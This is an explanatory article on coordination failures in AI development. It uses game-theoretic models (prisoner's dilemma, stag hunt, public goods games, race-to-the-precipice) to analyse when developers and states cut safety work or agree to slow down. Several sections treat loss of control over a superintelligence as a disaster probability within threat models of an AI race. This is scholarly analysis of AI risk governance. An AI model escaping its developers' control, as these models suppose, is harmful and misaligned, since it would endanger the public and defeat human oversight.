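# Coordination failure in AI development and deployment: how individually sensible choices produce collectively bad outcomes

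## Players, payoffs and the games used to describe them

A coordination failure occurs when several parties each make the best choice for themselves, given what they expect the others to do, but the outcome is worse for all of them than another they could have reached. Arms races and polluted lakes are familiar examples. In artificial intelligence, one worry is that the companies building the most capable systems may each cut safety work short for fear that a rival will release first. Another is that the people and businesses using those systems may each use an AI tool heavily for their own benefit and so crowd a service or market that everyone shares. Economists and political scientists study such situations with game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose.

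### The players and what holding back means

A developer trains frontier AI models, the most capable of their day, and sells access to them. A deploying firm uses a developer's AI in its own operations. An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions, such as buying, negotiating or writing code, on behalf of a person or organisation, called the user. Bystanders make no choice in the game but are affected by its results. A company can hold several of these roles at once.

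For a developer, holding back mostly means spending time and money before a release. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) list testing a system's safety and security, assessing its likely social effects, delaying its release until there is evidence that it is safe, and abandoning projects that fall short. They say a developer "cooperates" if it keeps up an acceptable level of this work and "defects" if it does not. Two cooperating developers can still compete hard on research and products. One drawback of cooperating is that a developer may lose first place, and being first may bring customers who find it troublesome to switch, as well as early access to scarce data, hardware and researchers. Askell and colleagues concede that first movers do not always have an advantage. Where the advantage is small, developers have less reason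 to skimp on safety.

A deploying firm holds back by introducing AI more slowly than it could, or by keeping staff to check the output. For users, *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of many AI assistants sharing an online service with a limit on requests. Each assistant can send as many requests as its user could benefit from, or hold back and send fewer. If too few hold back, the service slows for everyone. The assistants do not know one another, have no way to agree on a norm, and act too fast for their users to approve each step.

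In each case, part of the harm from not holding back falls on people other than the chooser. Economists call such an effect, whether harmful or beneficial, an externality. Askell and colleagues illustrate it with a 2018 recall of more than 8,000 Volkswagen vehicles over a possible brake fault. A brake failure could injure pedestrians as well as the people in the car, and pedestrians who aren't Volkswagen customers cannot punish the company by shopping elsewhere.

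### Three games for two players

Suppose two developers each have a model nearly ready. Each must either test for three more months (cooperate) or release now (defect), without knowing what the other will do. A player can get one of four payoffs, which have standard letters: R, the reward, if both cooperate; P, the punishment, if both defect; T, the temptation, for defecting while the other cooperates; and S, the sucker's payoff, for cooperating while the other defects. The payoffs represent everything the player cares about, which may include money, reputation and the welfare of strangers.

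The game is a prisoner's dilemma when T > R > P > S. Suppose these payoffs are 3, 2, 1 and 0. If the rival tests, a developer gets 3 by releasing now and 2 by testing. If the rival releases, it gets 1 by releasing now and 0 by testing. Releasing is therefore a dominant strategy, a choice that gives a player the highest payoff whatever the others do. Both developers release and get 1 each, although both would have got 2 by testing. Their choices also form an equilibrium, meaning that no player gains by changing only their own choice. A developer that switched to testing alone would fall from 1 to 0. Promising each other beforehand to test would not help, because each developer does better by breaking its promise, whether or not the other keeps theirs.

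The name "prisoner's dilemma" comes from a story in which a prosecutor questions two suspects separately and each does better by confessing. The mathematician Albert Tucker invented the story to explain a game that Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher had tried out on colleagues at the RAND Corporation in 1950, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997).

Changing the payoffs slightly gives a stag hunt, in which R is larger than both T and P, and S is still the lowest. Two hunters can bring down a stag only together, while either can catch a hare alone. In the Stanford Encyclopedia's figures, a shared stag is worth 4, a hare is worth 3 whatever the other hunter does, and waiting for a stag alone is worth 0. A hunter has no reason to cheat a partner who is sure to turn up. But a hunter who thinks the partner will turn up with probability p expects 4p from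 the stag and 3 from the hare, and so should go for the stag only if p is above three quarters. Each hunter needs assurance that the other will turn up, and a believable promise can supply it.

In deadlock, each player prefers mutual defection to mutual cooperation (T > P > R > S). Oye (1985), in *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy*, a study of why states cooperate, gives the example of two superpowers that both prefer an arms race to arms control. One player with these preferences is enough to rule out an agreement that benefits both. Oye passes on the advice to check for deadlock before asking why the parties to a conflict failed to realise a common interest.

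| Game | T | R | P | S | Equilibria | What stands in the way of mutual cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | Both defect | Each gains by defecting, whatever the other does |
| Stag hunt | 3 | 4 | 3 | 0 | Both cooperate, or both defect | Doubt about the other player |
| Deadlock | 3 | 1 | 2 | 0 | Both defect | Neither player wants it |

Two developers may both release early because each doubts the other will wait, or because each would gain from releasing early even if the other waited. Their early releases alone don't show which game they are in, and researchers dispute which one fits the AI race. The answer matters for policy because assuring a developer that its rival will wait doesn't remove the gain from releasing early.

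### Many players: the public goods game

Most of the situations in AI involve more than two parties. The usual model is the public goods game. Each of n players has one unit and either puts it into a common pot or keeps it. The pot grows by a factor k, and all n players share it equally, including those who put nothing in. In the version that Willis and colleagues use, a player receives

payoff = k × (number of cooperators) / n, plus 1 for a defector.

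The game is a dilemma when k lies between 1 and n. Each player gets k if everyone contributes and 1 if nobody does, so full cooperation makes everyone better off only if k exceeds 1. Each unit contributed returns only k/n to the contributor, which is a loss when k is below n. *Social Catalysts, Not Moral Agents* (2026), an experiment with groups of ten AI agents, has the same structure with k = 3, so each contributed token returns 0.3 to its giver.

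With ten players and k = 2, the payoffs run as follows.

| Cooperators | Each cooperator gets | Each defector gets | Total for the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 1.0 | 10 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 1.2 | 11 |
| 5 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 15 |
| 6 | 1.2 | 2.2 | 16 |
| 9 | 1.8 | 2.8 | 19 |
| 10 | 2.0 | – | 20 |

If all ten cooperate they get 2 each, and if all defect they get 1 each. A lone defector among nine cooperators gets 2.8, and a lone cooperator among nine defectors gets 0.2. Whatever the others do, a player who switches from cooperating to defecting keeps 1 and loses 0.2 from their share of the pot, a net gain of 0.8. The other nine lose 0.2 each, an externality of 1.8 in all, so the group as a whole ends up 1 worse off.

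The middle rows show that a pact among only some of the players can be worth joining, provided that it is large enough and its members can hold one another to it. Six cooperators get 1.2 each, more than the 1 they would get if nobody cooperated, even though the four free riders get 2.2 each. With only five cooperators, that advantage is gone. Members need to hold one another to the pact because each of the six would still earn more by leaving while the other five stayed.

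### Numbers, anonymity and repetition

Larger groups make restraint less rewarding for the person who practises it. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (Dasdan, 2025) states this as a general feature of such games, and it follows from the formula. With k still at 2, a contribution returns 0.5 to its giver in a group of four, 0.2 in a group of ten and less than 0.01 in a group of 256, the largest that Willis and colleagues test. The payoff to each player when everyone cooperates is the same at every group size. The return to the giver falls partly because the game assumes that players divide a fixed pot. Some goods are not divided this way; each person's benefit from clean air, for example, does not shrink as the population grows. The Stanford Encyclopedia cites Brennan and Brooks, who argue that in realistic cases the temptation to defect does not depend on the number of players.

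Oye's reasons for expecting trouble in large groups do not depend on that assumption. With more parties, it is harder to find out what each one wants and to negotiate terms. It is also more likely that at least one party is short-sighted, badly organised or unable to tell whether the others are keeping their word. Punishment is harder to target too. In a two-player game retaliation hurts only the offender, but in a group of twenty, a player who stops cooperating to punish one defector also hurts the eighteen who did nothing wrong, and they may retaliate in turn.

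Anonymity makes cooperation harder to sustain. In the games that Willis and colleagues set up, players learn how many others cooperated in the last round but not which ones, so they can't build reputations or single out defectors for punishment or exclusion.

If the players meet only once, there is no later round in which to reward or punish, and the argument for defecting in a prisoner's dilemma stands. Repetition changes the sum. Suppose each player cooperates until someone defects and then defects for ever, a strategy called grim trigger. Let d be the weight a player gives to the next round relative to the present one, which can equally stand for the probability that a next round takes place. Game theorists call this the shadow of the future. Cooperating throughout is worth R/(1 − d). Defecting now is worth T once and P in every later round, or T + dP/(1 − d). Cooperation pays at least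 as well when

d ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

With the two developers' payoffs of 3, 2 and 1, the threshold is one half. In the ten-player public goods game it is 0.8/1.8, or about 0.44, and with 256 players it is still just under one half. Group size therefore hardly changes the threshold, as long as everyone notices every defection and carries out the threat. That is a strong assumption in a large anonymous group, and under grim trigger a single mistake ends cooperation for good.

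Even when the threshold is met, repetition makes cooperation possible but does not guarantee it. Suppose d is 0.8 and the two developers choose between grim trigger and permanent defection. Two grim-trigger players earn 10 each over the whole game. A permanent defector facing grim trigger earns 7 and leaves the other with 4, and two permanent defectors earn 5 each. These payoffs form a stag hunt. Cooperating is now the best reply to a cooperator, but each side still has to believe that the other will start by cooperating. Askell and colleagues also note that a repeated prisoner's dilemma may have payoffs more like those of a stag hunt.

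Cooperation also depends on whether the players know when the game will end. If both know which round is the last, they have no reason to cooperate in it, so they have no reason to cooperate in the round before, and so on back to the first. In experiments, people seldom behave this way until the last few rounds are near. Oye adds that the payoffs must stay roughly the same from round to round, which is a harder condition to meet. A surprise attack that cripples the enemy is closer to a one-off game, even if the two states have long been neighbours. Askell and colleagues suspect that very rapid AI progress would have a similar effect, because one company could gain a lead that leaves its rivals no chance to respond.

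### Harm to the players and harm to outsiders

In the games described so far, defection hurts the players themselves, who would all welcome a way out. Defection can also harm people outside the game. Suppose that, in the deadlock game from the table, two early releases also reduce bystanders' payoffs by a total of 5, while two delayed releases don't affect them. If both developers release early, they get 2 each, but the total for society is −1. If both delay, they get 1 each and the total is +2. Because both developers prefer the early releases, they would still release early even if they trusted each other completely and could verify every promise.

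Many real cases mix the two. Askell and colleagues describe a race to the bottom in which safety falls below both the level the companies would prefer and the level that is best for society, which may differ. Suppose competition pushes every developer down to one month of testing, when all of them would prefer that everyone test for four and the public interest calls for nine. An enforceable agreement among the developers can move them from one month to four. Bystanders also benefit from those three extra months, but only because their interests happen to align with the developers'. The developers gain nothing from the remaining five months, so they won't agree among themselves to add them unless they care about bystanders for their own sake. Some may. Askell and colleagues treat companies as pure profit-seekers only to examine a bad case, and they find the assumption implausible.

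Agreements among players can also hurt outsiders. A price war is a dilemma for the firms in it but benefits their customers, and firms that cooperate to end one are fixing prices. Oye recounts that in the 1930s, states that could not agree on open trade worldwide formed smaller trading zones at the expense of the countries left outside.

Addressing this sort of harm requires making the outsiders' losses part of the players' own payoffs. Regulation, liability and taxes can do so by lowering a player's payoff from the harmful choice. Askell and colleagues point to cases where this is difficult. Courts cannot easily assign a diffuse harm, such as a general loss of trust in online sources, to one company. Future generations cannot sue over harm done to them, and a catastrophe may cause more damage than the company responsible could pay for.

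## When an AI race is a prisoner's dilemma and when it is not

By the end of July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a petition asking the US government to support an international framework that could limit the speed of AI development. The signatories said that competitive pressure keeps any company from slowing down alone. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 called this a classic prisoner's dilemma in *美媒：想慢但又怕被对手超越，美国AI公司陷入“囚徒困境”* (2026), which relayed a report by the American outlet Axios. AI might be safer if everyone slowed down, but a company or country that slowed down alone would risk losing commercially, strategically and technologically.

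Others make the same claim about countries. A philosophy teacher's August 2026 post, *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, quotes two of them to dispute it. Leopold Aschenbrenner argued in 2024 that arms control would be unstable in the early phase of superintelligence (AI far more capable than people at almost everything), because a country a few months behind might never catch up. Hunter Ash wrote in 2026 that a country can own nuclear weapons without firing them, whereas building a superintelligence is the same act as using it, so a country that held back would have nothing to retaliate with. Ash concluded that the winner would take everything and that the race could not be paused.

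What companies have said and done in public fits a prisoner's dilemma and a stag hunt equally well. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, reported that the four biggest AI labs endorsed a slower pace of development within nine hours of one another in September 2026. If they meant it, they prefer mutual restraint to mutual racing (R > P), which rules out deadlock. Their reluctance to slow down alone suggests that they would rather race than hold back while a rival races (P > S). It is still unclear whether a developer would race even if it were certain that its rivals had stopped, as in a prisoner's dilemma (T > R).

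### The risk at which building alone stops paying

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma* gives a simple model of that choice. Two rivals each decide whether to build a superintelligence. If neither does, nothing changes and both get 0. If one side builds it first and keeps it under control, that side gains W and the other loses W. With probability q the winner loses control, and both sides suffer a disaster worth −D. If both build, each has an even chance of finishing first. The four payoffs are then:

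- R (neither builds) = 0
- T (building alone) = (1 − q)W − qD
- P (both build) = −qD
- S (only the rival builds) = −(1 − q)W − qD

W drops out of P because each side is as likely to lose it as to gain it. Building alone beats mutual restraint only if (1 − q)W is greater than qD, or equivalently if q is less than W/(W + D). Below that threshold the game is a prisoner's dilemma. Above it, mutual restraint is each side's best outcome and the game is a stag hunt. In both games, P is higher than S unless disaster is certain, so a side that expects its rival to build does better by building too.

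If a disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good (D = 9W), the threshold is W/10W, or 10%. The table uses this ratio with W set at 1. It also shows how confident a side must be that its rival will hold back before holding back is the better choice. That minimum confidence is (1 − q)W/(qD).

| Risk of losing control (q) | T | R | P | S | Game | Confidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
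| 5% | 0.50 | 0 | −0.45 | −1.40 | Prisoner's dilemma | No level is enough |
| 10% | 0 | 0 | −0.90 | −1.80 | Boundary | 100% |
| 12% | −0.20 | 0 | −1.08 | −1.96 | Stag hunt | 81% |
| 20% | −1.00 | 0 | −1.80 | −2.60 | Stag hunt | 44% |

The philosophy teacher considers a ratio of nine conservative, because losing control could mean extinction. A ratio of 99 would lower the threshold to 1%. Ash had written that deterrence fails unless the probability of doom is "well north of 50%", but in this model the threshold reaches 50% only if winning is at least as good as the disaster is bad.

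The threshold also doesn't depend on how bad it would be to lose the race, the factor Aschenbrenner and Ash stress. It compares building alone with mutual restraint, and a side loses to its rival in neither case. A worse defeat does raise how confident a side must be that its rival will hold back. In the 20% row, if the loss from defeat were 5 instead of 1, the required confidence would rise from 44% to 71%. Fear of losing therefore makes the stag hunt harder to solve but doesn't turn it into a prisoner's dilemma. A treaty would have to let each side check that the other had stopped, but strictly speaking it would not need penalties.

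### What changes when the assumptions change

The model assumes that losing is as bad as winning is good. If losing is less bad, a third game called deadlock is possible at very low risk, in which both sides prefer a race to mutual restraint. With D still at 9W but a loss of only half of W, this happens when q is below about 2.7%, so the prisoner's dilemma covers only the range from 2.7% to 10%. If one side is more likely to win the race, it may prefer racing to mutual restraint while its rival does not.

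Another assumption is that the first superintelligence prevents any later one from doing harm, so only the winner's control matters. If the loser's system could also cause a disaster, joining a race would add to the danger. In the extreme case, either system causes the disaster if its maker loses control, and the two failures are independent. With D = 9W, each side then does better by holding back even if the other builds, once q exceeds W/D, or about 11%. Game theorists call this a harmony game, in which each side's best choice is to hold back whatever the other does, so neither needs assurance that the other will hold back.

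The model also uses the same risk, q, for a lone builder and for two racing builders. The threshold depends on the lone builder's risk, which could be lower because a developer whose rivals have stopped has more time for testing. If that risk fell to 5%, a 20% risk in a race would not be enough to keep both sides in the agreement, because each would be tempted to let the other stop and then continue carefully by itself.

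One commenter on the post objected that W could be as large as D or larger, because a disaster kills everyone alive but a winner might be able to use the resources of much of the universe for its own ends. If W were three times D, the threshold would be 75%. The commenter first dismissed this because real decision-makers don't reason that way, but then thought of a more personal motive. Someone who expects superintelligence to cure ageing may see it as the difference between dying and living almost indefinitely. The philosophy teacher replied that few government officials consider life extension, though the heads of AI companies might. The formula can't settle the matter, because each player's valuation of the prize is one of its inputs.

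The July 2025 blog post *Why AGI is not like climate change* argues that the race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can match people at most mental work) is a lasting prisoner's dilemma. Overfishing starts as one too, but the fish run out, so cheating brings in less each year and everyone can see the damage. An AI lead does not run out, rivals can't easily observe it, and there may be only one round. These are good reasons to doubt that the problem will solve itself. But the post's payoff table assumes that building alone is better for the builder than mutual restraint, which is the point in dispute, and the blogger concedes that the game moves towards a stag hunt if a racer is likely to lose control of what it builds.

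Katzke and Futerman (2024) had already described the race between states as a "trust dilemma", another name for a stag hunt. They start from the premises used to justify racing, that superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage and that states put survival first. They argue that a race on those premises risks war between great powers, the undermining of liberal democracy, and loss of control. In terms of the threshold, these dangers count against building even for a country that trusts its engineers.

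### When the careful developer can still win

In these arguments, holding back means not building at all. Companies more often choose between careful and careless development, with the race going on either way. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models that choice. Teams must complete a fixed number of steps to reach a large prize. A careful team pays for precautions and moves at speed 1. A careless team skips them and moves at a speed s greater than 1, but with probability q it suffers a disaster that wipes out its gains.

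When the prize is close and far larger than any earnings along the way, the payoffs reduce to four terms, measured in units of the prize divided by the number of rounds a careful team needs. Two careful teams tie and split the prize, so each gets R = 1/2. When a careless team faces a careful one, the careless team gets T = (1 − q)s and the careful team gets S = 0. Two careless teams get P = (1 − q)s/2 each. The speed s multiplies the careless payoffs because Han and colleagues count earnings per round, and a faster team finishes in fewer rounds.

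The teams are better off if all are careful when 1/2 exceeds (1 − q)s/2, or q is above 1 − 1/s. To find out what teams would actually do, Han and colleagues simulate a population of 100 players who tend to copy whoever is doing better. The behaviour that spreads is the one that does better against a rival equally likely to be careful or careless. Care therefore spreads when 1/2 exceeds (1 − q)s plus (1 − q)s/2, or q is above 1 − 1/(3s). They call the range between these two values of q the dilemma zone, where carelessness spreads although every team would be better off if all were careful. Below it is the innovation zone, where carelessness spreads and is also best for the teams. Above it is the compliance zone, where care spreads and is best for the teams.

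If skipping safety makes a team 1.5 times as fast, the boundaries are 33% and 78%. The payoffs translate into the standard two-player games as follows.

| Disaster risk (q) | T | R | P | S | Game | What spreads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.20 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0 | Deadlock | Carelessness |
| 50% | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0 | Prisoner's dilemma | Carelessness |
| 70% | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.23 | 0 | Stag hunt | Carelessness |
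| 90% | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.08 | 0 | Stag hunt | Care |

The dilemma zone thus contains two different games. Under the simplified payoffs in *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020), carelessness is a dominant strategy only up to 1 − 1/(2s), or 67%. Between 67% and 78%, each team would be careful if it were sure the other would be too, but uncertainty still moves the population towards carelessness. Assuring each team that the other will be careful could solve the problem in this range, but not below 67%.

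These percentages are much higher than the 10% in the earlier example, largely because a careless team loses only its winnings in a disaster here. The boundaries would be lower if a disaster left the team worse off than if it had never entered. The measure of welfare averages the racers' payoffs and leaves out everyone else, so when Han and colleagues warn that regulation could do harm in the innovation zone, they mean harm to the racers. They do test a version in which racers share the damage, and the boundaries do not move when the prize is near.

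Adding teams enlarges the dilemma zone until the compliance zone disappears, because a larger field is more likely to include a careless team that beats the rest. Reciprocity doesn't help much. Han and colleagues add players who start out careful and then copy their rival's last move, a strategy that often sustains cooperation in repeated games. When the prize is near, adding these players doesn't move the boundaries between the zones. When the prize is distant, earnings along the way matter more and teams are usually careful. If the risk of disaster is low, the dilemma can even reverse, with teams more cautious than is best for the group.

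### Two models of rival countries

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a report from the research organisation RAND, reaches a more conditional conclusion than its title suggests. In its model, two identical countries choose once, at the same time, between a baseline pace and a faster one that gives less weight to reducing risk. Exactly one country will develop AGI, but both will benefit from it. Both hold the same beliefs about the advantage of being first and the risks of haste.

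When the advantage of being first exceeds the perceived risks of acceleration, the countries tend to accelerate and can get stuck in a race that both would like to leave. When the perceived risks are larger, they may still accelerate, but cooperation becomes more stable. This second case resembles a stag hunt. The report compares a riskier route to AGI with a safer one. AGI arrives whichever the countries choose, so the report can't show whether they would agree not to build it. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), a later RAND paper, adds existential and other large-scale risks that accumulate, and finds that they could create conditions for cooperation.

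Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, consider a moratorium on superintelligence and allow one country to be ahead. Each country races or pauses. Racing makes a country more likely to win but brings a 15% chance of catastrophe if it does, while pausing brings none. A safe win is worth 1, and a catastrophe costs both countries C. A country prefers to pause alongside a pausing rival when

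C ≥ A × L × (1 − e^(−0.15/u)) / 0.15 − 1.

A is the winner's advantage, from 0 (none) to 1 (winner takes all). L is the country's chance of losing when both countries make the same choice. The greater the uncertainty, u, the less a lead or a burst of speed affects who wins.

For two equal countries with L = 0.5, A = 1 and u = 0.1, the formula gives a threshold of about 1.6, below which the game is a prisoner's dilemma. A companion formula, for a country whose rival is racing, gives a second threshold of about 8.9. Between the two thresholds the countries are in a stag hunt, which Roussel and colleagues call "Trust", and above 8.9 each country pauses whatever the other does. If the winner's advantage, A, falls from 1 to 0.7, the lower threshold falls from 1.6 to 0.8. Sharing the benefits of AI could therefore help make a pause stable, even if the danger stayed the same.

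A gap between the countries creates a problem that the symmetric models don't capture. Suppose the leader has an 88% chance of winning when both make the same choice, and C is 2, enough for equal countries to sustain a pause. The leader will pause even if its rival races, because it has little to gain from racing. But racing against a paused leader raises the laggard's chance of winning from 12% to 38%, so the laggard races. Roussel and colleagues call this "Subversion". Trust would not prevent it, since the laggard races because it expects the leader to pause.

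They conclude that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium if those countries think losing control would be bad enough. They think the room for one is limited now but growing, citing open letters, opinion polls and the safety institutes that governments have founded since 2023. This evidence shows rising concern, but not that any government thinks losing control would be bad enough to meet the model's threshold. Two of the seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which published a call to prohibit superintelligence until it is safe and has public support. The 15% risk is their estimate from surveys of AI researchers, whose answers vary widely. Even when both countries pause, one of them still wins safely in the model, so its "moratorium" works like a slower and safer race.

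### Which features of a race change the game

The models disagree about numbers partly because they build different situations into the payoffs. Askell and colleagues give a general condition that helps to sort those situations out. If a developer thinks its rival will cooperate with probability p, cooperating pays better when

pR + (1 − p)S > pT + (1 − p)P.

From this they identify five factors that favour cooperation. High trust raises p. Shared upside raises R, the payoff when both developers are careful. Low exposure raises S, the payoff to a careful developer whose rival cheats. Low advantage reduces T, the payoff from cheating a careful rival. Shared downside reduces P, the payoff when both are careless.

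Rearranging the condition as p(R − T) > (1 − p)(P − S) shows that the factors have different effects. In a prisoner's dilemma, R − T is negative and P − S is positive, so the condition fails at every level of trust. Raising R or lowering T until R exceeds T turns the game into a stag hunt, in which lower exposure (a higher S) and a worse shared downside (a lower P) reduce the amount of trust required.

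In the earlier example of two developers, T = 3, R = 2, P = 1 and S = 0. If customers begin to avoid hastily released models and T falls to 1.5, each developer will test as long as it is more than two-thirds sure that the other will. If carelessness by both also provokes a public backlash that cuts P to 0.5, each needs to be only more than half sure. Raising S to 0.5 while P stays at 1 has the same effect.

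Lowering P does not always help. If P falls below S while T is still greater than R, the developers are playing chicken, a game in which each wants to race if the other holds back and to hold back if the other races. Askell and colleagues note that more trust makes cooperation less attractive in such games. A developer that is sure its rival will hold back does better by racing.

Several features of the AI industry affect more than one factor. A prize that goes mostly to the winner raises T and lowers S. Askell and colleagues expect close competition to make the problem worse, because a small gain in speed can then change who comes first. In the model of Roussel and colleagues, however, a wider gap makes the leader less tempted to race but the laggard more tempted, and a mutual pause is easiest to sustain between equals.

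### Acting on the risk one believes in

All these thresholds depend on the players' beliefs, which differ. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma* collects public statements from the heads of AI companies. Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk of xAI have put the chance of disaster at 10% or more, which reaches the threshold if D is nine times W. Sam Altman of OpenAI has said only that the chance is "not zero", and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind that it is probably not negligible. Either of those last two estimates could be above or below the threshold.

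A developer may also judge the danger from its own system differently from the danger from AI in general. Suppose, with D = 9W and W = 1 again, that each of two developers puts its own risk of losing control at 3% and its rival's at 30%. By its own estimates, each developer gets 0.70 from building alone, 0 from mutual restraint, −1.35 from a race and −3.40 from letting the rival build alone. Each now sees a prisoner's dilemma, although the average of the two risks is 16.5%, well above the 10% threshold. Evidence that AI in general is dangerous may not persuade either developer to stop, because each can apply it to the other's system, unless they believe that their own could fail too.

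Governments may see the risk differently from companies. When Amodei called for a slowdown in September 2026 and Altman and Musk agreed, President Trump said that "very negative forces" were raising exaggerated concerns, according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown, in call echoed by rivals Altman and Musk*. A leader who thinks q is close to zero sees at best a prisoner's dilemma, whatever the company heads believe. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) also cites the worry that officials might knowingly accept a double-digit risk of losing control to avoid falling behind a rival. The paper adds that even developers who try to act responsibly will disagree about what is safe, and that the least cautious may decide the outcome for everyone.

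Beliefs about the rival's intentions also matter. Rendall and colleagues doubt that China is racing towards superintelligence. They see neither the secrecy nor the technology controls of the nuclear arms race, and they cite research that traces the claim that China is racing mostly to people and organisations associated with the United States. But they warn that China may feel compelled to race if Americans act on that claim. In a stag hunt, a false belief that the other side is racing is enough to start a race that neither side wanted.

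## How far rivals cut safety, and when they slow down

Most of the games above give each rival two choices, such as testing or releasing now. In practice a developer decides how much to test and how fast to move, and it can change its mind when a rival advances. An older model covers how far teams cut safety to win a single race. A newer one covers when two firms that can change speed at any moment would slow down together without a government forcing them to.

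### A race in which precautions cost speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random capability c between 0 and a maximum µ, with every value equally likely. The team then chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow it down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score finishes first. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

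A team gets 1 if it wins safely and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever causes it. If another team wins safely, it gets 1 − e, where e is the "enmity" between the teams. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it thinks losing is as bad as a disaster. The maximum skill, µ, sets how much skill matters compared with risk-taking. Dropping every precaution adds 1 to a team's score, which is enough for the weakest team to overtake a fully careful strongest team if µ is 0.5, but usually not if µ is 5.

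Suppose that all the teams know one another's capabilities, and that the best team leads the second-best by Δ. The leader chooses a safety level s. If the runner-up accepts defeat, it gets (1 − e)s. To win, it must set its own safety just below s − Δ, which gives it a payoff of almost s − Δ. Undercutting the leader therefore pays when

s − Δ > (1 − e)s, or equivalently s > Δ/e.

The leader can be as safe as Δ/e without tempting the runner-up to cut safety enough to win. It has no reason to be less safe than that, because it wins anyway and more safety raises its payoff. If its lead, Δ, is at least e, it can take every precaution. Teams further back would have to cut safety even more to win, so they do not affect the leader's choice.

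With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, the leader's safety level is 0.2/0.5 = 0.4, and the race ends in disaster 60% of the time. The expected payoff is 0.4 for the leader and 0.2 for the runner-up. If the leader raised its safety to 0.6, the runner-up would therefore cut its own safety enough to win, because it could get nearly 0.4 that way and only 0.3 by losing. In equilibrium, the runner-up sets its safety at 0.2, just low enough to overtake the leader if the leader becomes any more careful. If both teams could bind themselves to complete safety, the same team would win, but the payoffs would rise to 1 for the leader and 0.5 for the runner-up.

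### Enmity, numbers and what the teams know

The overall risk is the average of the risk over all possible leads. With n teams, the average lead is µ/(n + 1), so adding teams tends to shrink the lead and leave the leader less room for caution. If µ and e are both 1, the average risk of disaster is 67% with two teams and 83% with five.

Armstrong and colleagues also consider teams that know less. If no team knows any capability, even its own, each has a 1/n chance of winning. Cutting safety by a small amount ε raises a team's chance by ε/µ, and winning is worth es more than losing, so the expected gain is esε/µ. The cut also adds ε to the risk of disaster if the team wins, which lowers its expected payoff by ε/n. The gain and loss balance at s = µ/(en), or at complete safety if that figure is above 1. If each team knows only its own capability, weaker teams cut safety more than stronger ones.

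The table gives the average risk of disaster, calculated from the formulas in *Racing to the Precipice*.

| µ | Enmity | Teams | No team knows any capability | Each knows only its own | Each knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 5 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

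Risk falls when enmity falls and when skill matters more (a larger µ). Extra teams usually raise it, but they can lower it when teams know only their own capability and µ is large. With µ at 5 and enmity at 0.5, the risk is 3.0% for two teams and 1.3% for five, because only weak teams cut safety and a weak team is unlikely to beat four others.

Complete ignorance is the safest condition in this model. Knowing everyone's capability can be more or less dangerous than knowing only one's own, as the second and third rows show. When capabilities are public, the danger comes from close races, because a leader with a rival just behind it has to cut safety sharply. Armstrong and colleagues thought that AI research in 2013 was close to complete ignorance, because teams knew what resources they had but not how hard the problem was or which approach would solve it.

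Enmity is easier to change than the technology. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) uses the same model to study a promise by developers to give part of any enormous future profits to good causes. Suppose two teams with µ and e both at 1 each pledge half the prize, and value a donated dollar at 60% of one they keep. A safe win is then worth 0.8 instead of 1, and losing to a safe winner is worth 0.3 instead of 0, so the teams have less to gain from beating each other. If capabilities are public, the average chance of a safe outcome rises from 33% to 51%, and each team's expected payoff at the start rises from 0.17 to 0.28. The promise has to be binding, however, and Bova and colleagues acknowledge that a winner might become powerful enough to disrupt the legal proceedings against it.

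### Luck, and racing at a loss

In the original model, the team with the highest score always wins, however small its lead. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2024) adds luck, so that a higher score makes winning more likely but not certain. Races are usually more dangerous when small leads matter more, because cutting safety then raises a team's chance of winning by more.

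Luck also changes what happens when rivals learn each other's capabilities. They may find that they are far apart and compete less, or that they are close and cut safety to get ahead. If luck plays a large part, the first effect is stronger, and public knowledge of capabilities is safer than private knowledge. *Racing to the Precipice* warns about rivals knowing too much about each other, but this warning therefore applies mainly to races that a small lead can decide.

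In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model firms that divide a limited budget between speed and safety. Spending on speed raises a firm's chance of reaching AGI first, while spending on safety lowers the risk of doom but delays AGI. When more firms split the same total resources, a larger share goes to speed and the risk rises.

They also find a critical market size above which firms race even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value. Dziuda explained to UChicago Harris (2026), the University of Chicago's public policy school, that a catastrophe would affect a firm whether or not it took part, so it "may as well participate" and hope to win. A company head can therefore expect a net loss from AGI and still spend heavily on building it.

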